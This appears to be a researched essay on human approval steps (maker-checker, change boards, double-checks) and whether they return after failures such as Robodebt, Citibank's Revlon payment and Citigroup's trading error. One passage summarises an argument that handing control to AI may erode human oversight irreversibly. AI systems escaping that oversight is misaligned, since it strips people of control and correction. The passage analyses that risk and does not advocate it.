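
The facts in the decision support the critics on the cause of the outage. The supervisor did not find that the board would have noticed the wrong settings. The board's job was to consider timing, possible effects and precautions, and it could have approved the change with the error still in it.

The supervisor has a better case that following the process would have limited the damage. The board was required to consider when customers receive their salaries, and staff made this change at the time of the month when most Swedes are paid and many bills fall due. Had the board reviewed the change properly, it would have had good reason to postpone it. A recovery plan might also have shortened the outage. Swedbank accepted that bypassing the process had probably slowed its analysis and made the effects worse.

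After the outage, Swedbank introduced mandatory annual training and began building a function into the system to enforce the change process. Software can enforce a process without a person approving every change. In *Automated Change Management*, a talk on Morgan Stanley's approach, Paul (2022) describes approving changes automatically after a program assesses their risk from data, and reports better delivery and lower risk.

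### How maker-checker erodes

A company can keep a two-person rule as official policy long after it has stopped working, most simply because people share a password. For example, a manager going on vacation might give her login to a clerk so that suppliers still get paid. The audit trail then shows two names on each payment, although one person entered and approved it. This can be worse than having no second approval, because the record makes the manager look responsible for payments she never saw.

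One person can also hold both roles openly, often because an office is small or a colleague has left. Barings gave Leeson both trading and settlement duties, then repeated the mistake when his work needed checking. According to The Independent, the bank assigned Leeson and a regional operations director to reconcile the Singapore accounts.

Temporary exemptions can become permanent if nobody has to end them. Barings also had one, though it was from a supervisory limit rather than maker-checker. UK banks normally had to notify the Bank of England before taking on an exposure above 25% of their capital. In 1993 the Bank of England gave Barings an "informal concession" from this rule, and took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry called the delay unacceptable but couldn't determine whether it contributed to the collapse. An expiry date would have forced someone to decide whether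 to renew the concession.

Automatic approval below a threshold is harder to criticize, since few companies want two people to approve every small purchase. But an employee who knows the threshold can stay under it. Jamie Petrone, a finance director at Yale's medical school, could authorize purchases below $10,000 on her own. Starting in 2013 or earlier, she ordered computers and other electronics in batches below that amount and sold them through an outside business, according to *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty* by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Connecticut. Yale lost about $40.5 million. A judge sentenced her to 109 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022).

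If every order was under $10,000, Petrone needed more than 4,000 of them. If someone outside her department had properly examined a random one in 200, they would have checked about 20. A limit on the total value of her orders would also have exposed the pattern, because her thefts averaged roughly $400,000 a month between 2013 and her arrest in 2021. Yale could have added either control and still let small purchases through without a second approval.

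## Two views on whether removed approvals come back

Yale could have checked one in 200 of a finance director's orders at very little cost. A company that has automated thousands of decisions a day may find it much harder to bring people back after a failure. One view, which can be called the lock-in view, is that once a company removes an approval step, everything around it changes until restoring the step is impractical. Others expect a cycle in which organizations add approvals after each failure, then start removing them again when the burden grows too heavy.

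### Why an approval might not come back

Suppose a software company makes 40 code changes a day, and a teammate takes 15 minutes to review each one. That is 10 hours of review a day, or five hours each for two people. The company then drops the reviews, gives its developers AI coding tools and grows to 1,000 changes a day. After a bad outage, its directors want a person to approve every change again. Review would now take 250 hours a day, or five hours each for 50 people.

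With only the original two reviewers, the company could spend 36 seconds reviewing each change. If the reviewers insisted on spending 15 minutes on each, they would finish 40 changes on the first day and leave 960 waiting.

Alternatively, a program can pick out the riskiest 4% of changes for the same two people to review properly. The company can then keep human approval for some changes even when growth in volume makes approving all of them impractical. But it depends on the program to rate risk correctly, because nobody will look at a dangerous change that the program rates as routine.

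Restoring approvals is hard for reasons besides volume. Developers who haven't read each other's code for two years know less about it, and the company has had no reason to train new reviewers. Customers and suppliers also adjust to the faster process. A supplier that gets paid within seconds of a delivery may stop keeping cash to cover a wait, and in securities markets the settlement deadline is fixed by rule. If only one company restores its approvals, it will release more slowly than its competitors every day, even if the approvals never prevent an outage.

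In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a much broader version of this argument about AI. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. In their account, companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, and close oversight may fail anyway because the AI systems do too much, too fast. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. The skill then declines before the automation arrives, which makes the automation more necessary. They believe this process could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence without anyone planning it.

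Evidence about payments and code changes can't settle a claim that large, because a bank doesn't lose control of its future by never restoring a second signature. But the bank faces some of the same pressures on a small scale, and researchers can observe what it does after a failure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress in AI continues without interruption. A serious failure could interrupt that progress.

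### Why approvals might keep returning

The best-known explanation of how safeguards wear away comes from Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial accidents. As he describes it in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move everyday practice toward the limit of what is safe. That limit is hard to see, especially in a system with several layers of protection, where dropping one layer has no immediate effect.

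A payments office could drift this way. The manager stops opening invoices because the clerk is reliable. The IT department raises the limit for automatic payment because the manager is checking. The clerk shares a password because there is a limit. Each saves some time, and nothing goes wrong until a payment arrives that only the missing checks would have stopped. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in separate departments had each made cost-saving decisions without seeing how those decisions combined.

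Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but Rasmussen thought they work only as long as somebody keeps up the pressure. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This confirms that his assumptions lead to drift, but it doesn't show how often real organizations behave that way.

Rasmussen explains how safeguards disappear, while research on "safety clutter", meaning safety work that takes time without making anyone safer, helps explain how they accumulate. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), draw on earlier work to describe two asymmetries. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and incidents often lead organizations to add tasks but rarely give them an occasion to remove any.

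Their own evidence comes from construction, where they ran focus groups with 29 safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 building sites. One participant reported spending more than 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms. After serious accidents, companies often imposed blanket requirements that also covered work without the relevant risk. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) quotes a superintendent who told the researchers, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not." The study did not establish that clutter causes injuries, and building sites differ from banks in many ways.

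It also supports only the half of the cycle in which rules are added. If rules are easy to add and hard to remove, they should accumulate, with no later round of removal. Rasmussen's drift may explain the other half, since people can stop following a rule years before anyone deletes it from the manual. Official removal may then need an organized campaign, such as the one against change advisory boards. Anyone looking for a cycle therefore has to check what people do as well as what the rules require.

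### Six outcomes after a failure

After a failure, companies often announce that they have "strengthened controls", a phrase that can describe very different changes. Sorting the results into six outcomes makes cases easier to compare. The examples again use the manufacturer whose program pays a $4,800 invoice without a manager's approval, this time after the program has paid a thief.

| Outcome after failure | What changes | What the manufacturer might do |
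|---|---|---|
| Approval restored | A named person must again allow every action that used to need approval | A manager releases every payment |
| Restored for fewer cases | A named person must allow some of those actions | A manager releases payments to new accounts |
| Replaced by an automated check | A program must pass the action before it takes effect | A program compares the account number with the supplier's contract |
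| Replaced by a holding period | The action waits for a set time, whether or not anyone reviews it | Every payment waits 24 hours |
| Liability reassigned | A different party bears the loss if it happens again | The bank agrees to refund payments to thieves |
| Nothing changed | The workflow runs as before | The program keeps paying |

A single failure can have several of these outcomes. Fines and compensation for past harm don't count as reassigning liability, because the next loss would still fall on the same party. The outcomes describe what an organization or regulator required, which staff might not follow.

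### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme strongly supports the view that human reviewers return after being removed. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income welfare recipients reported with what their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year.

The government automated the process in 2015. Information Age explains that a program divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings, and automatically raised a debt if the estimate didn't match what the person had reported. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales.

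Averaging fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is $26,000, so the program estimates she earned $1,000 every fortnight and treats her as having failed to report $13,000. An officer who saw the date she lost her job could have recognized the mistake. The official inquiry, a royal commission, said the program had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

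About 526,000 people received debt notices. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. In November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized that June, according to an overview of the inquiry by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

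The Conversation reported that the department would keep using averaging to assess debts, but would add "proof points" and give its compliance staff a new role, so the government did not simply return to the old process. This is closest to "restored for fewer cases", because the change applied to debts that were based on averaging alone. Requiring more evidence may have mattered as much as bringing back staff.

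The royal commission reported only in July 2023, so it did not restore the human role. It identified "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The Australian Government's *Government Response* includes a commitment to put humans "back at the centre of human services", but that commitment doesn't specify which decisions must wait for a person.

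Robodebt also gives some support to the lock-in view. At its 2016 rate, the department was sending about 52 times as many notices as its officers used to review. For officers to review every notice again, the department would have needed far more staff. The government instead stopped raising the kind of debt that had made such volumes possible.

### California's SB 1120

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, a process called prior authorization. California law already prohibited any "individual" other than a physician or a suitably qualified health professional from refusing care on those grounds, but it did not mention software.

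The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based even partly on medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation and, where applicable, the patient's history and circumstances. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and it took effect the following January, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

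The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) cited, as one reason to act, a class action's unproven allegation that UnitedHealth used an algorithm to cut off rehabilitation for elderly and disabled patients. Insurers replied that they did not use such tools in isolation and that health professionals monitored the tools. They objected most to a requirement, absent from the final law, that the reviewer work in the same or a similar specialty as the treating provider. The state senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0.

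California law, then, had never removed the clinician's approval, but that approval could weaken in practice, as maker-checker does. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a program at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, flagged claims whose treatment wasn't on an approved list for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and was used only after patients had received care.

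Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 75,000 hours at 15 minutes each. The longer reviews would have required more than 200 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna had kept a named approver but didn't have enough approvers to examine the claims. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, told reporters that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

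SB 1120 is therefore best understood as strengthening an approval the law already required. Its outcome is "restored for fewer cases", because its ban on software decisions covers those that go against the patient. Whether software may approve care automatically is less clear, because the law also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. The law sets no minimum review time. Under the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), insurers must let the regulator inspect their tools, but to find another case of batch signing, the regulator would also need to examine how clinicians use them.

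Four other states passed bills in 2025 against using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Digital Health Insights counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. These laws leave out many patients, because federal law generally exempts employers' self-insured health plans from state insurance rules, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The Trump administration has also proposed that Congress override many state AI laws.

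Meanwhile, automation has continued. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose. The federal government is testing AI for certain prior authorizations in traditional Medicare, the public program mainly for older people. A requirement for human approval can return for one kind of decision while software takes over related ones.

### What each view predicts

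Both cases were relatively favorable to restoring approvals. The Australian welfare department had no competitors, and SB 1120 applied to rival insurers at the same time, so none lost business to another by obeying it. Amazon's 2026 review rules for its own engineers are a harder test, because a company that slows itself down has to accept the competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues would add that governments can't be relied on to solve the problem, since they face their own pressure to automate.

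If the lock-in view is right, organizations that have automated at high volume would rarely restore approval for every action. They would mostly add automated checks, reassign liability or change nothing. Any approvals that return would cover a small share of actions, and an organization would be less likely to restore them the longer it had gone without them. If the cycle view is right, human approval would return soon after a visible failure, often for more actions than the failure justifies. Staff would later start to bypass the new approvals, or managers would grant exemptions from them.

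Both views are compatible with approvals being restored for fewer cases, so it matters what share of actions a person approves and how that share changes. If the software company reviews 40 of its 1,000 daily changes after one outage and 100 after the next, that looks like accumulation. If it still reviews 40 when it makes 4,000 changes a day, the share has fallen from 4% to 1%, even though nobody has removed an approval.

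Neither view easily explains holding periods. They slow an automated process down again, which is unlikely under the lock-in view where deadlines are tight and competition is strong. But they need no reviewers, so an organization can impose one on a million payments as easily as on ten. If holding periods return more often than approvals do, the main obstacle to restoring approvals is probably a shortage of reviewers, not a need for speed.

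Famous failures are a biased sample for testing whether removed approvals come back. Suppose 1,000 companies remove an approval and 50 of them later have a failure. Five of the failures make the news, and four of those five companies restore the approval. Of the other 45 companies, five restore it. Someone who studied only the famous cases would find that 80% of companies restored the approval, when the true figure is 18% of the companies with failures and less than 1% of those that removed the approval. These numbers are invented, but public anger and official inquiries plausibly make companies more likely to restore an approval after a famous failure.

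Famous cases can also exaggerate how much a missing approval mattered. Rasmussen pointed out that people routinely depart from written rules, so after any accident investigators can easily find someone who broke one. Reporters also cover new rules after a disaster more often than exemptions granted years later, so published accounts probably record the return of approvals more reliably than their later removal.

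## How many errors human approvers catch

Whether a removed approval is worth restoring depends partly on how many errors the approver would catch, a number companies rarely publish. Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders is unusually well documented because a court established what each of its three reviewers had seen and believed.

### Three approvals of one misunderstanding

On August 11, 2020, Citibank intended to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It paid the interest but also sent them $894 million of its own money, which repaid the outstanding loan in full three years early. The fullest public account is *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

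Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Revlon was moving some lenders into a new loan and had decided to pay every lender the interest owed so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

By default, Flexcube sent payments out by wire. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to select the three fields listed in the bank's manual (FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL) and enter the wash account's number in each.

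Under Citibank's six-eye procedure, the maker and the checker both worked for the contractor Wipro in India, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough, so the maker set only that one. The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was going to the wash account, and the approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed."

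As the checker released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." The warning did not show how much money would leave, or whether it was interest, principal or both. The checker knew the interest had to leave the bank, so the warning fit what he expected, and he clicked yes.

Any of the three reviewers might have noticed a mistyped account number, but they were unlikely to notice a mistake about what the fields did, because they all misunderstood the fields in the same way. The approver also heard the checker's conclusion before reaching his own. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. They would have had a much better chance of catching the mistake if the screen had shown the outgoing total of about $902 million, and a program could have compared that total with the money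 Revlon had supplied for interest.

The next morning, the same checker ran a routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits and quickly found the missing principal. He still believed he had set the fields correctly, but the comparison showed where the money had gone.

Some lenders returned about $385 million, while the managers of the others refused to return roughly $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it. The Second Circuit vacated that ruling in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due. Citibank settled with all ten managers that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. After the first ruling, the law firm Cadwalader suggested that loan agreements include a clause for recovering mistaken payments, which reassigns liability but doesn't help a reviewer notice the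 mistake.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose clerks enter 100,000 payments and get 1% of them wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. Two checkers review every payment, and each of them misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the first checker leaves 200 errors and the second leaves 40 of those. The share of all payments that remain wrong is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004

or 0.04%. If the second checker misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, all 200 remain:

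0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

or 0.2%, five times as many. The second checker then adds nothing, even though she would catch 80% of errors if she worked alone. A company therefore can't learn what she adds by testing her separately. It has to count how many errors she stops among those the first checker has already passed, for instance by planting known errors in her queue.

Most pairs of checkers probably fall between these extremes. They may catch different typing errors but share a misunderstanding of how the software works. For a mistake like Citibank's, even the first checker's 20% is far too optimistic.

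### 711 warnings in one box

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a larger input error in London on May 2, 2022. The main accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

A trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

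The trader did check the size, but in a field that was wrong that morning. The field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block covered the total value of the basket but couldn't display it because of the missing data. A final confirmation box did show a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked OK.

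Automated controls stopped most of the order:

| Control | Orders stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on the size of each order | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejection by the trading system, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspension after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

Together these stopped about 94% of the order by value, but 42 orders worth $24.6 billion could still trade. The trading program limited the damage further by selling in small slices over the day. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4%.

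The staff who monitored trading did not stop the order. One team was covering for absent colleagues and failed to escalate 284 alerts. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the error by opening a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet in their favor.

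Within two weeks, Citigroup had added a hard block on any basket worth more than $4 billion. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that a hard block in London would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup also cut the limit for each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, and tightened a control that suspends trading in a share when its price moves. These changes fit the outcome "replaced by an automated check" because they took decisions from the trader without giving them to a second person. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

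The new limits also have gaps. A $3 billion basket is more than 50 times what the trader intended, but it could go through under the $4 billion limit if no single order in it was too large, so a person still has to check the total.

A third error at the bank, in April 2024, did get past a second person. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) relays a Financial Times report that Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted. Citigroup did not confirm the amount, but said that no money could have left the bank and that the episode supported its efforts to eliminate manual processes.

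In each of these cases, someone caught the error by looking at a balance or a trading position instead of the original instruction. This is a good reason to keep such checks and run them quickly. But we can't tell from these cases how often approvers fail, because the news rarely covers wrong payments that an approver sent back.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Better numbers come from hospitals, where many nurses must ask a colleague to check a medicine before giving it. Researchers can watch both the check and the giving of the dose.

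In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses completed some form of double-check for 93.5% of them, but only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. In almost all the other checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. She might announce the dose she had calculated and ask her colleague to confirm it. The researchers call this a "primed" check, and the email to Citibank's approver had much the same effect.

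Where the rules required a check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check than without one, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Where checks were optional, nurses did them for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check, a statistically significant difference. These nurses may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to ask for a check, or careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway. The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checks work.

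Other studies give mixed results. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 of them and found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one. Some of the individual results did favor two:

- In a trial on three wards for older patients, covering 129,234 doses, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors.
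- In an observational study of 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked.
- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of those told to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who checked alone. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. But the two groups handled different medicines, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, which the double-checking group received.

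The trial on the three wards implies that a second checker prevented about one recorded error per 1,160 doses. At the children's hospital, checks took an average of 6.4 minutes. If they took as long on the wards for older patients, preventing one error would require about 124 hours of checking. That much time might be worthwhile for a drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for a mild laxative.

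Checks can also fail completely under pressure. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step but did not recognize the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, the median participant completed only one of the seven items in a double-check.

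The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* is a reply to Koyama and colleagues. The institute agrees that high-quality studies are lacking but still recommends independent checks in selected cases. That seems reasonable, because most of the disappointing evidence concerns checks that were not independent. British researchers registered a study of routine double-checking in August 2026. In their entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2026), they estimate that such checks cost the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year.

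### Code review

Code reviewers often have no right answer to compare the code with, unlike a nurse checking a syringe against a prescription. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. These developers knew they were looking for flaws, whereas a teammate who reads an ordinary change between other tasks has less reason to suspect one.

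Review can still reduce the number of faults that reach users. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) examined three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. It estimated that leaving many changes unreviewed was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation by reviewers with up to five. The study was observational, and a team in a hurry might both neglect reviews and write worse code. As in the hospital results, how reviewers took part seemed to matter at least as much as whether a review took place.

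### Conditions for an effective approval

At 6.4 minutes per request, an approver can check about 65 requests in a seven-hour day. If 1% of them are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors, she finds one roughly every two days. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, she finds one about every nine months. She is unlikely to check the requests in between with the same care, or to keep catching 80% of the errors.

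One solution is to send approvers only the requests most likely to be wrong or most harmful if they are. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, recommends concentrating double-checks on higher-risk situations. Nurses in those studies skipped checks because they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, had no colleague available, or believed the risk was low.

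A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, seems to contradict this advice, but other differences between the units may explain its results. Of the units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs, 71% reported at least five errors a year, compared with 27% of units that checked all drugs and 38% of units with no second check. If fewer checks caused more errors, the units with no second check should have had the highest percentage. Units that check only high-risk drugs may treat sicker babies or report errors more honestly, and the comparison did not adjust for such differences.

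The approver also needs information that did not come from the requester. For a payment, this could be the supplier's contract or the amount received from the customer. For a code change, it could be the effect on a test system. A warning helps only if it looks different when something is wrong. The warning that funds would leave the bank was true of both the payment Citibank intended and the one it made.

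Approvers also have to be able to refuse. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. An engineer whose refusal would delay a launch may feel similar pressure. A high approval rate doesn't show whether approvers feel this pressure. UK change advisory boards rarely rejected major changes, which could mean that the proposals were good, that members found it hard to object, or that they couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones. Planted errors would help to distinguish between these explanations too.

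### What catch rates leave out

Defenders of two-person rules can object that catch rates leave out the thefts these rules deter. For example, requiring a second nurse at the opioid cabinet may discourage theft even if she never corrects a dose, and the studies of medication errors would not count that benefit.

This objection is sound for fraud, but a checker can make honest mistakes either more or less common. A clerk may take more care because someone will read her work, or less because someone else will catch her mistakes. Suppose she makes errors in 1% of payments when she works alone. With a checker who misses 20% of errors, her error rate would have to rise above 5% before more errors got through than with no checker. With a checker who misses 90%, a rise to just over 1.1% would be enough. A careless checker can therefore increase the number of errors that get through while still deterring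 theft.

A company that keeps an approval mainly to deter fraud should judge it by total losses rather than by how many requests the approver rejects. A program may also provide some of the same protection. The FCA noted that a hard block on the value of a basket reduces the risk of deliberate abuse as well as typing errors. A dishonest trader could still stay below the limit, as the finance director at Yale did.

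## What accounting and card-security rules require of automated deployment

A company may have to keep human approvers even if it decides they catch too few errors, because auditors and regulators check for human approval. The rules that matter most for software are the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers companies listed in the United States; the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers businesses that handle card data; and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. All three allow a program to put new code into production, but they differ on who has to approve the code first, and auditors often expect more than the wording requires.

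### How Sarbanes-Oxley reaches software releases

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 after "spectacular audit failures and corporate malfeasance", in the words of the PCAOB, the board the law created to oversee auditors. Section 404, which does not mention software, requires a company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

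Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor looks for material weaknesses. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material error in its accounts in time. If there is even one, the auditor cannot call the controls effective. But AS 2201 does not require one person to write code and another to release it.

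Auditors care about code changes because programs calculate many of the figures in the accounts. Suppose a payments company uses a program to charge merchants a 1.5% fee. In March the auditor recalculates a few hundred fees and finds them correct. If a developer can replace the program in April without anyone else's approval, the March test is weak evidence that fees were correct for the rest of the year.

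The auditor therefore also tests IT general controls, which keep all of a company's systems working properly. Wegner CPAs' guide, *AICPA’s New Standard On Auditor’s Risk Assessment*, includes segregation of duties and controls over new software among them. If these controls work, AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person. The auditor can rely on a previous year's test of the fee program after confirming that nobody has changed it.

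AS 2201 refers auditors to an appendix of the PCAOB's *AS 2110* for the risks that computers add. An earlier version of that appendix, in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, gives the example of IT staff who gain more access than their duties require, "thereby breaking down segregation of duties". This passage describes a risk but doesn't itself require companies to separate developers from deployers. That requirement arises when the auditor asks how the company addresses the risk, and companies usually answer that developers can't put their own code into production.

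An auditor typically starts with a list of the year's changes, picks a sample, and asks to see the request, test results, approval and name of the person who released each one. The auditor then compares who can write code with who can deploy it. Under AS 2201, asking staff is never enough by itself. Inspecting documents provides better evidence, and repeating the control provides better evidence still. Software vendors pass these expectations on to customers. For example, TIBCO's *IT Controls to Consider* lists controls over program access and application changes.

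Companies often fail these tests. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) traces many material weaknesses to letting the same people develop code and change production. It says DevOps tools and greater developer autonomy have increased the number of deficiencies. It also cites a review of disclosures through 2022, in which IT problems had for the first time become the most common issue in adverse opinions.

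This is limited evidence against the claim that automated pipelines are at least as safe as approval boards. Under AS 2201, auditors judge a deficiency by the error it could allow, so a company can have a material weakness even if every figure in its accounts is correct. The increase may mean that companies dropped their old controls before building replacements that auditors would accept.

### Three people or a scanner

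Card networks contractually require businesses to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), which is more specific about who reviews code. Version 4.0.1 (2024) requires a manual or automated review, or both, of all custom software before release. If people do the review, they must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know how to review code and write it securely, and management must then approve the change. Someone counts as management if the company has formally made them accountable for releases and they are neither the author nor the reviewer. Releasing manually reviewed code therefore takes three people.

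Neither condition applies to a purely automated review. The company still needs documented approval of the change from an authorized person, but that person doesn't have to read the code. So PCI DSS requires more people when a colleague reviews the code than when a scanner does. This is an odd incentive, because a colleague can notice a misunderstood tax rule that a security scanner would miss.

Many companies probably follow a stricter rule than PCI DSS sets. *Code Reviews*, a guide that the compliance firm SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, tells companies to use a reviewer other than the author for both manual and automatic reviews. It cites Requirement 6.3.2, but in version 4.0.1 that requirement covers software inventories. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy* also requires a reviewer other than the author and makes no exception for scanners.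 A company that follows either document will meet the current rule on who reviews code, but may wrongly believe that PCI DSS requires a separate reviewer even for automatic reviews.

PCI DSS also requires companies to separate production from their development and test environments, and to divide roles between these environments so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". One reason it gives is that, when roles are divided, a person would have to collude with someone else to make an improper change. The standard does not require a person to carry out the deployment.

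### The EU rule for every change

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires financial firms to keep the functions that approve a change independent of those that request and implement it. Firms must also check that the change meets security requirements, test it, document its purpose and timing, and have a way to reverse it.

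These rules apply to every change to software, hardware or security settings. AFME, a trade association for European banks and other financial firms, had asked regulators to narrow the scope because it would include many routine updates. The Commission kept the broad scope, reasoning that changes carry risks "regardless of their scale". Its rules allow for differences in firms' size and risk, so correcting a rounding error presumably requires less scrutiny than introducing a new payments platform.

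It is less clear whether a teammate can give the approval. DORA, the research program, recommends using peer review to satisfy segregation of duties, with the approval recorded in the team's development platform. If "function" in the EU rule means a person's role in one change, a teammate who did not work on that change would qualify. If it means a department, the approver has to come from outside the development team. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), written by an official of Malta's financial supervisor, advises firms to separate "approvers and implementers" for major changes, which fits either reading. The safer choice is an approver outside the team, such as a release manager, who could approve changes in the same platform within minutes instead of at a biweekly meeting.

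### A pipeline that meets all three

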